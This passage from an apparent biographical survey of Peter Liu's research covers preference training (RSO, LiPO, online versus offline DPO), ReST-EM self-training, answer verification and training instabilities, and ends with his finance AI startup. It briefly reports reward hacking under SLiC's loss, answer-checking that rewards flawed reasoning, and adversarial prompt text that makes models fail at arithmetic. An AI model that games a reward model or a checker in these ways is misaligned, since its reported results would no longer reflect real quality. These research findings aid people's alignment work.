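Their main argument was that, statistically, the pairs used to estimate the best model $P^*$ should be drawn from $P^*$ itself. DPO used comparisons between outputs of other models, and SLiC-HF used outputs of the SFT model. Pairs from other sources can still help, since the preference formula holds for any two outputs, but a limited dataset gives a poor estimate of $P^*$ if it mostly compares texts that the finished model would rarely write.

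Nobody can sample from $P^*$ directly, so their method, RSO, approximates it by rejection sampling. The SFT model writes 64 outputs, a reward model scores them, and the software accepts each one with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the outputs it has not yet accepted. With β at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, an output that scores 0.5 below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 1 below has a 14% chance. The process repeats until eight outputs remain, and the reward model then labels pairs of them. A β near zero keeps only the top scorers, which puts too much trust in an imperfect reward model. A very large β accepts everything, which amounts to sampling from the SFT model.

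The next table shows how often Google's PaLM 2 model rated the trained model's output above the reference, for Reddit summaries and conversations with an assistant.

| Loss | Source of pairs | Reddit TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Existing comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO | SFT model's outputs | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| DPO | Rejection sampling (RSO) | 71.9% | 41.0% |
| SLiC | Existing comparisons | 60.5% | 15.7% |
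| SLiC | SFT model's outputs | 67.3% | 30.7% |
| SLiC | Rejection sampling | 69.3% | 32.6% |
| SLiC relative to SFT | Rejection sampling (RSO) | 70.8% | 38.6% |

On dialogue, most of the improvement came from replacing the existing comparisons with the model's own outputs, and rejection sampling added only one or two points. Rejection sampling helped more clearly in the human evaluation. With DPO's loss, raters preferred the RSO model's summary 48% of the time, that of the model trained on existing comparisons 21%, and that of the model trained on SFT outputs 10%. For dialogue, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%.

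SLiC's original loss also showed signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. On the Reddit data, the reward model used in training scored its outputs higher than those of the other losses, but PaLM 2 scored them lower.

RSO, unlike DPO, needs a reward model. In the main experiments the reward model had 11 billion parameters and the model being trained had only 770 million, so some of RSO's advantage over DPO may come from the reward model's larger size. When both models had 11 billion parameters, RSO's lead over DPO shrank to one point on Reddit summaries but was still 17 points on dialogue.

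### Learning from ranked lists

Training on pairs of outputs wastes information when someone has ranked a whole list. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treated preference training as a ranking problem, like ordering web search results. In this framework, DPO and the SFT-relative version of SLiC are two ways of handling a list of two outputs. Tianqi Liu and Zhen Qin contributed equally to the paper, and Peter Liu was the eleventh of twelve authors.

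Suppose a reward model gives three outputs quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO and SLiC learn the same thing from both lists, because only the order matters to them. The paper's preferred method, LiPO-λ, uses DPO's loss for every pair in the list but multiplies each by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

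Here ψ is an output's label and τ is its current position in the model's ranking. The first factor is large when the outputs differ greatly in quality. It is about 50 times larger for the best and worst outputs in the first list than for those in the second. The second factor gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

With lists of eight, PaLM 2 rated LiPO-λ's Reddit summaries better than the references 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.1% for DPO and 67.2% for SLiC. Those margins are within the statistical uncertainty. LiPO-λ's lead was clearer on dialogue, where it scored 47.9%, DPO 44.8% and SLiC 42.1%. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summaries 40% of the time and DPO's 19%, but on dialogue the rates were closer, at 27% and 20%. LiPO-λ was the only method that kept improving as the lists grew longer. The paper appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025.

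### Offline and online training

SLiC-HF, DPO, RSO and LiPO are offline methods, which learn only from outputs that exist before training begins. PPO is an online method, in which the model keeps generating new outputs during training and learns from their scores. As a model trained offline changes, its outputs become less like the examples it is learning from, and it can become very good at telling those examples apart without generating better outputs.

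Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind found evidence of this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained models online and offline with the same loss and the same human comparisons. On all four datasets, the online models reached a higher peak and did better at a given distance from the SFT model. The offline models were better at picking the preferred output of a pair but wrote worse responses. Larger networks and other loss functions did not close the gap. Both kinds of model eventually overfitted and got worse as training went on.

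*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Meta, measured how much the gap matters in a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on mathematics and on general requests. The study included GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each output against others for the same prompt. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness that uses GPT-4 as judge and corrects for length.

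| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new outputs from an updated model every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

In this comparison, the loss function mattered much less than whether the outputs came from a recent version of the model. Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, and updating the model that generates the outputs only every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating it at every step. These results count against training on a fixed dataset, but they support Liu and colleagues' view that a simple pairwise loss can replace reinforcement learning.

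It is less obvious why fresh outputs should help, because the reward model that labels them learned from the same human comparisons and adds no new information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline training lead to equally good models under idealized assumptions. But in their experiments on Reddit TL;DR, online DPO clearly beat offline training with the same data and number of training steps. Of the explanations they tested, the best supported was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn more from the same comparisons, and its labels for new outputs convey what it learned. Tianqi Liu and colleagues had given the same reason for using a reward model in RSO two years earlier.

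Swamy and colleagues list SLiC-HF among the offline methods, which fits its direct version better than its sample-and-rank version. The sample-and-rank version closely resembles their own "online" procedure, in which the SFT model generates 25 outputs per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. Lanchantin and colleagues describe RSO as closer to online DPO than ordinary offline training is, though not fully online.

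Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) go further in defending offline training in their reply, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They argue that much of the advantage of repeated sampling comes from having a separate preference model. They train such a model on the existing comparisons and replace the yes-or-no labels with its estimated probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one output is better. Their method performed about as well as repeated rounds of DPO without generating any new outputs, and took about 42% less training time. Their controlled experiments used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the results hold for much larger ones.

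Other researchers still see a basic difference between DPO and RLHF. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO can produce a different model from the one RLHF aims for when an implicit assumption fails. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns that DPO performs worse when a model's outputs move away from the comparison data, and suggests running it online.

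DPO and online methods are now much more prominent than SLiC. Lanchantin and colleagues call DPO and GRPO the "gold standard" for this stage of training, and Swamy and colleagues observe that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning. Recent reviews of offline methods, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), focus on DPO and its variants. There seems to be no published count of models trained with SLiC's loss. SLiC's sample-and-rank procedure is closer to current practice, since it resembles iterative DPO. Iterative DPO also has the model write several outputs, uses a preference model to pick the best and worst, and trains on that pair, but it then repeats the cycle with the updated model.

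## Self-training, and the move from Google DeepMind to Twenty Labs, 2023 to 2026

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, and a reward model trained on them makes mistakes. In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's outputs more cheaply, by comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program on test cases. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used these checks for self-training, in which a model learns from those of its own outputs that pass. Liu was one of 41 authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Avi Singh, Rishabh Agarwal and John Co-Reyes led the project, and Liu and five others took part in discussions.

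### Training on answers that pass a check

The method, ReST-EM, is a simpler version of an earlier one called Reinforced Self-Training (ReST). EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. One round of ReST-EM works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of problems from high-school competitions. For APPS, a collection of programming tasks, it writes 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory tasks.
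2. Software marks each solution as right or wrong, using the known answer or the test cases.
3. The software keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate the training data.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the solutions they kept. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

Suppose that 4 of the 32 solutions to a problem are correct. All four go into the training set, and the software discards the other 28. If the reward *r* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, training maximizes

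$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r(x, y_i)\,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Only four terms of this sum are nonzero, so training makes those four solutions more probable. If the new model then solves the problem in 12 of 32 attempts, ten of the 12 solutions go into the next training set. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing. If the model's success rate on a problem is one in eight, 32 attempts include a correct solution about 99% of the time. At a rate of one in a hundred, that falls to about 28%, so many of the hardest problems are left out of the training set.

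The link to expectation-maximization comes from a lower bound on the probability of success. Let *O* = 1 mean that a solution succeeds. For any distribution *q* over solutions,

$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(O=1 \mid x, y)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl[q \,\|\, p_\theta\bigr]$$

The KL term measures how far *q* is from the model's own distribution. The best *q* gives wrong solutions no weight and weights correct ones by their probability under the model. Sampling and filtering approximate this *q*, and fine-tuning then moves the model towards it. In the ideal version, neither step can lower the bound. That guarantee covers only the training problems, so it does not rule out overfitting.

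ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller version of PaLM 2 and by 6.34 points for the large version. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, whereas an earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found the opposite. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence for their conclusion, although the large model started from a higher score, which usually makes further gains harder.

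Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but accuracy on new problems did not. On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round, and the large model reached 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, a second round lowered scores both on APPS itself and on HumanEval, another programming test. The likely cause is overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH. A single round with three times as many MATH solutions reached 40.3%, so repeating the process still seemed better than collecting more data at once. Chance may explain part of that difference, because the team could not afford to repeat the runs, and in another test training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000.

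Most of what the model learned carried over to other tests. The large model, fine-tuned on MATH, scored higher than every other model in the comparison except GPT-4 on a Hungarian high-school final exam. Neither the MATH nor the APPS version lost much on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks. Restarting from the original model in each round helped with this carry-over. Continuing from the previous round's model, as ReST does, gave similar results on APPS but much worse ones on HumanEval.

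For math problems, ReST-EM checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning passes if its answer is correct. Such solutions became much more common when the team gave the model the correct answer as a hint, as an earlier method called STaR does. ReST-EM therefore does not use hints.

### Why model-written solutions worked better

Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions gave better results than fine-tuning on human-written ones. Part of the advantage came from quantity, because MATH has one human solution per problem and ReST-EM keeps up to ten. To control for this, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once and compared training on the human solution to each with training on one random correct solution from the model. The model's solutions still gave better results. The team attributed this to models learning more easily from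 text that resembles their own.

The human solutions in MATH are also terse, which may matter as much. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (Yixin Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared them with more detailed solutions by GPT-4. Yixin Liu did the work as an intern from Yale University, and Peter Liu was the last of five authors. The table shows the large PaLM 2 model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems. In a majority vote, the model writes 64 solutions and the most common answer is taken as its answer.

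| Solutions used for fine-tuning | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 47.6% | 79.4% |
| Human-written | 32.8% | 49.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4 | 34.8% | 54.2% | 83.4% |
| Both | 35.6% | 55.2% | 82.8% |

The GPT-4 solutions covered only 6,473 training problems, while the human ones covered 11,000, yet they raised the majority-vote score by five points more. GPT-4 is a different model from PaLM 2, so resemblance to PaLM 2's own writing cannot easily explain this result. *Beyond Human Data* therefore shows that model-written solutions can beat the human ones in MATH, but it does not show that they beat good human teaching material in general.

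### Choosing among answers

The table also shows a large gap between writing a correct solution and recognizing it. Even without fine-tuning, the model solved 79.4% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, but its most common answer was right only 47.6% of the time. Yixin Liu and colleagues trained the model to judge solutions as well as write them. The software shows it a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the words "The above candidate solution is", and compares the probabilities of the next word being "correct" or "incorrect":

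$$S = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + p(\text{incorrect})}$$

If the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the solution scores 0.75.

SLiC would have taught this judgement more directly, by making correct solutions more probable than incorrect ones. The paper argues that SLiC's loss suits summaries better than mathematics. A few tokens can decide whether a solution is correct, but its likelihood depends on every token, so one number would have to represent both how probable the text is and whether the solution is correct. Asking the model for a verdict in words separates its judgement of correctness from the solution's likelihood.

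The judging model worked best in combination with voting. The software grouped the 64 solutions by answer, kept the eight largest groups and had the judging model choose among them. This raised accuracy from 55.2% to 58.8%, compared with 57.0% when the judging model chose among all 64 solutions. Of the paper's headline gain of 11.2 points over the original model's majority vote, 7.6 points therefore came from fine-tuning on human and GPT-4 solutions and 3.6 from judging. With a smaller PaLM 2 model, voting alone reached 38.8%, while no version with a judge exceeded 36.6%.

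Training as a judge also seemed to improve the model's own solutions. After a little more training on writing solutions, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 35.6% to 37.6%. That is ten more of the 500 problems, a difference small enough to be chance.

A system also needs a way to detect when none of a model's answers is good. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) continued Liu's earlier work with Jie Ren on systems that withhold poor outputs. The 2022 detector used a model's internal vectors and a description of its training data, which are hard to obtain for very large models. The new method needs only the probabilities of a few tokens.

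The model writes four answers to a question and then evaluates them in one of two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the software labels the answers A, B, C and so on, and reads off the probability of each letter. This has three problems:

- The order of the answers affects the result, so the software shuffles them and averages.
- Two correct answers split the probability between them, which makes the model seem less confident than it is.
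- If every answer is wrong, the model still has to pick one, unless the list includes "None of the above".

The true-or-false version evaluates one answer at a time and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. A hybrid picks the answer by multiple choice, takes its probability of "Yes", and subtracts the probability of "None of the above". If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.5. The software can then replace low-scoring answers with "Sorry, I don't know".

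Ren and colleagues tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions for which the best-scoring answer was true. AUC, the same measure as AUROC in the work on unfamiliar images, shows how well the scores separate true answers from false ones and is given as a percentage.

| Score (large PaLM 2 model) | Accuracy | AUC |
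|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.23 | 39.80 |
| Likelihood per token | 52.75 | 50.09 |
| Multiple choice | 58.26 | 53.17 |
| Multiple choice with "None of the above" | 58.13 | 72.59 |
| True or false | 59.12 | 73.79 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 58.14 | 75.34 |

Sequence likelihood was worse than guessing, partly because it favours short answers. Adding "None of the above" hardly changed which answer the model picked but made its confidence far more informative. Ren and colleagues prefer the hybrid, although the simpler true-or-false question did almost as well on AUC and slightly better on accuracy. The method was much less useful with GPT-3, where the best AUC was only 51.66. A language model graded the TruthfulQA answers, and its grades matched people's 90% to 95% of the time, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

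### Later training on checkable answers

ReST-EM learns only from correct solutions, and learning only from good outputs had done little for summaries in the SLiC-HF experiment. Later methods for mathematics make use of the failures too. GRPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta included in their 2025 comparison, usually scores a solution by how far its reward is from the average for the same problem, in standard deviations:

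$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

With 4 correct solutions out of 32, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct solution scores about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38, so training makes the four correct solutions more probable and the 28 wrong ones less probable. If all 32 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, as in ReST-EM.

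Newer methods also collect fresh solutions more often than ReST-EM, which does so only between rounds. This makes ReST-EM easier to run with very large models, but the Meta study found that more frequent updates worked better on mathematics. ReST-EM's automatic checks have therefore remained in use more than its long rounds.

### Predicting failures in large training runs

Liu also studied why large Transformers sometimes stop learning partway through pre-training, under settings that had worked for smaller ones. Few researchers have the resources to repeat such a run to find the cause. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small models fail in the same ways at a high learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Liu was the second of 16 authors. The experiments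 used decoder-only Transformers and the C4 text collection, both of which Liu had used in earlier papers.

One failure begins in the attention layers. A Transformer compares a query vector $q_i$ from one token with a key vector $k_j$ from another, and turns the results into attention weights:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. If a token's scores for two others are 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If they grow to 20 and 10, almost all the weight goes to one token, and the layer can no longer combine information from several. The known remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales the queries and keys before the comparison. Another failure occurs late in training, when the scores behind the model's word probabilities drift towards very negative values. A small penalty prevents this drift.

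To measure stability, the team trained each model at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and averaged how much worse the results were than the best one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\bigl[\min(\ell_i, \ell_0) - \ell^*\bigr]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the final loss at one learning rate, $\ell^*$ is the lowest of the seven, and $\ell_0$, the loss before training, limits the effect of a run that fails completely. With qk-layernorm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at the highest rate. Sensitivity still increased with model size, and adding layers increased it faster than widening them did.

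Every run in which the largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had failed. Wortsman and colleagues then used a curve fitted to the smaller models to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that score, and therefore fail, at a learning rate of 0.01 without qk-layernorm. They trained the model, and it failed. This is one successful prediction of a known fault, and the study did not cover sudden spikes in the loss, another common problem in large runs.

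The same approach uncovered a less familiar fault involving AdamW, the standard training algorithm. AdamW divides each update by a measure of recent gradient size plus a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. In the largest models, the gradients had shrunk to about the size of this constant, so the updates became too small. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

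Liu also co-wrote *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) with Freeman, Culp and many others. The paper found that text inserted into a prompt could make leading models give wrong answers even to one-digit additions, and that further training reduced the problem without eliminating it.

### Twenty Labs and Compound

There is no public record of when Liu left Google. The most recent of the 13 papers on Liu's Hugging Face account is LiPO, from February 2024, and Liu's company launched its product in October 2025, so Liu probably left between those dates.

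Twenty Labs has an office in San Mateo, California, and calls itself an applied research lab for "augmenting knowledge workers, starting with finance". Its job advertisement, *Founding Design Engineer*, lists Liu as founder and hiring contact and gives the staff size as one to ten. According to the advertisement, the founders all write code, and the team includes people from Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Microsoft, and finance and consulting firms.

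Liu's co-founders are Yijia Liang and Yao Zhao. Zhao is very probably the Yao Zhao who co-wrote PEGASUS, SLiC and the self-evaluation paper with Liu, since Twenty Labs says it was founded by Google DeepMind researchers, in the plural.

The product, Compound, is an AI tool for financial analysts. It launched on 16 October 2025, according to *Compound* (2025), its page on Product Hunt, a website for new products. In the launch post on the same site, also titled *Compound*, Liang wrote that the company wanted to automate routine work such as rebuilding a similar spreadsheet model for every deal and searching PDFs for figures. Liang argued that AI had made software developers more productive but had not yet done the same for people in finance.

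An add-in for Microsoft Excel followed. Its marketplace listing gives no release date, but the screenshots date from May 2026. According to Compound, the add-in can read workbooks with many sheets, edit cells and formulas, and import figures from company filings, transcripts and other documents the user stored with the service. It saves each edit to the cloud and keeps earlier versions.

The company promotes Compound as an analyst that users "can trust", but neither the launch post nor the Excel listing gives accuracy figures. An unofficial copy of the product's website, Compound's *The AI Analyst for Finance*, bases the claim on detailed citations and calculations in ordinary Excel formulas, which users can check. According to the same copy, Compound chooses among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for each task. If that is accurate, the company builds on other developers'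 language models, whereas Liu's research at Google was mostly about training them.

In its job advertisement, the company writes of delivering "AGI to finance" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work). This is recruiting language and weak evidence of Liu's own views. Liu appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or governance.

### Uncertain attributions

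Some online records may confuse Liu with other people. LLMpeople lists Liu under Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and under the report on its language model Command A. The directory gives no source for this, and its biography of Liu mentions only Google and Twenty Labs. A similar name also appears in connection with Google's Gemma 2, but there is no first-hand confirmation in either case that this is the same person. Neither model's report is on Liu's Hugging Face account, but this is weak evidence against a connection, because the account also omits papers that are certainly Liu's, such as MeanSum.

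Liu's University of Toronto page links to Twenty Labs and RadPod without describing either. A radiology service is named RadPod, but it is unclear whether the link refers to that service or what role, if any, Liu has in it.
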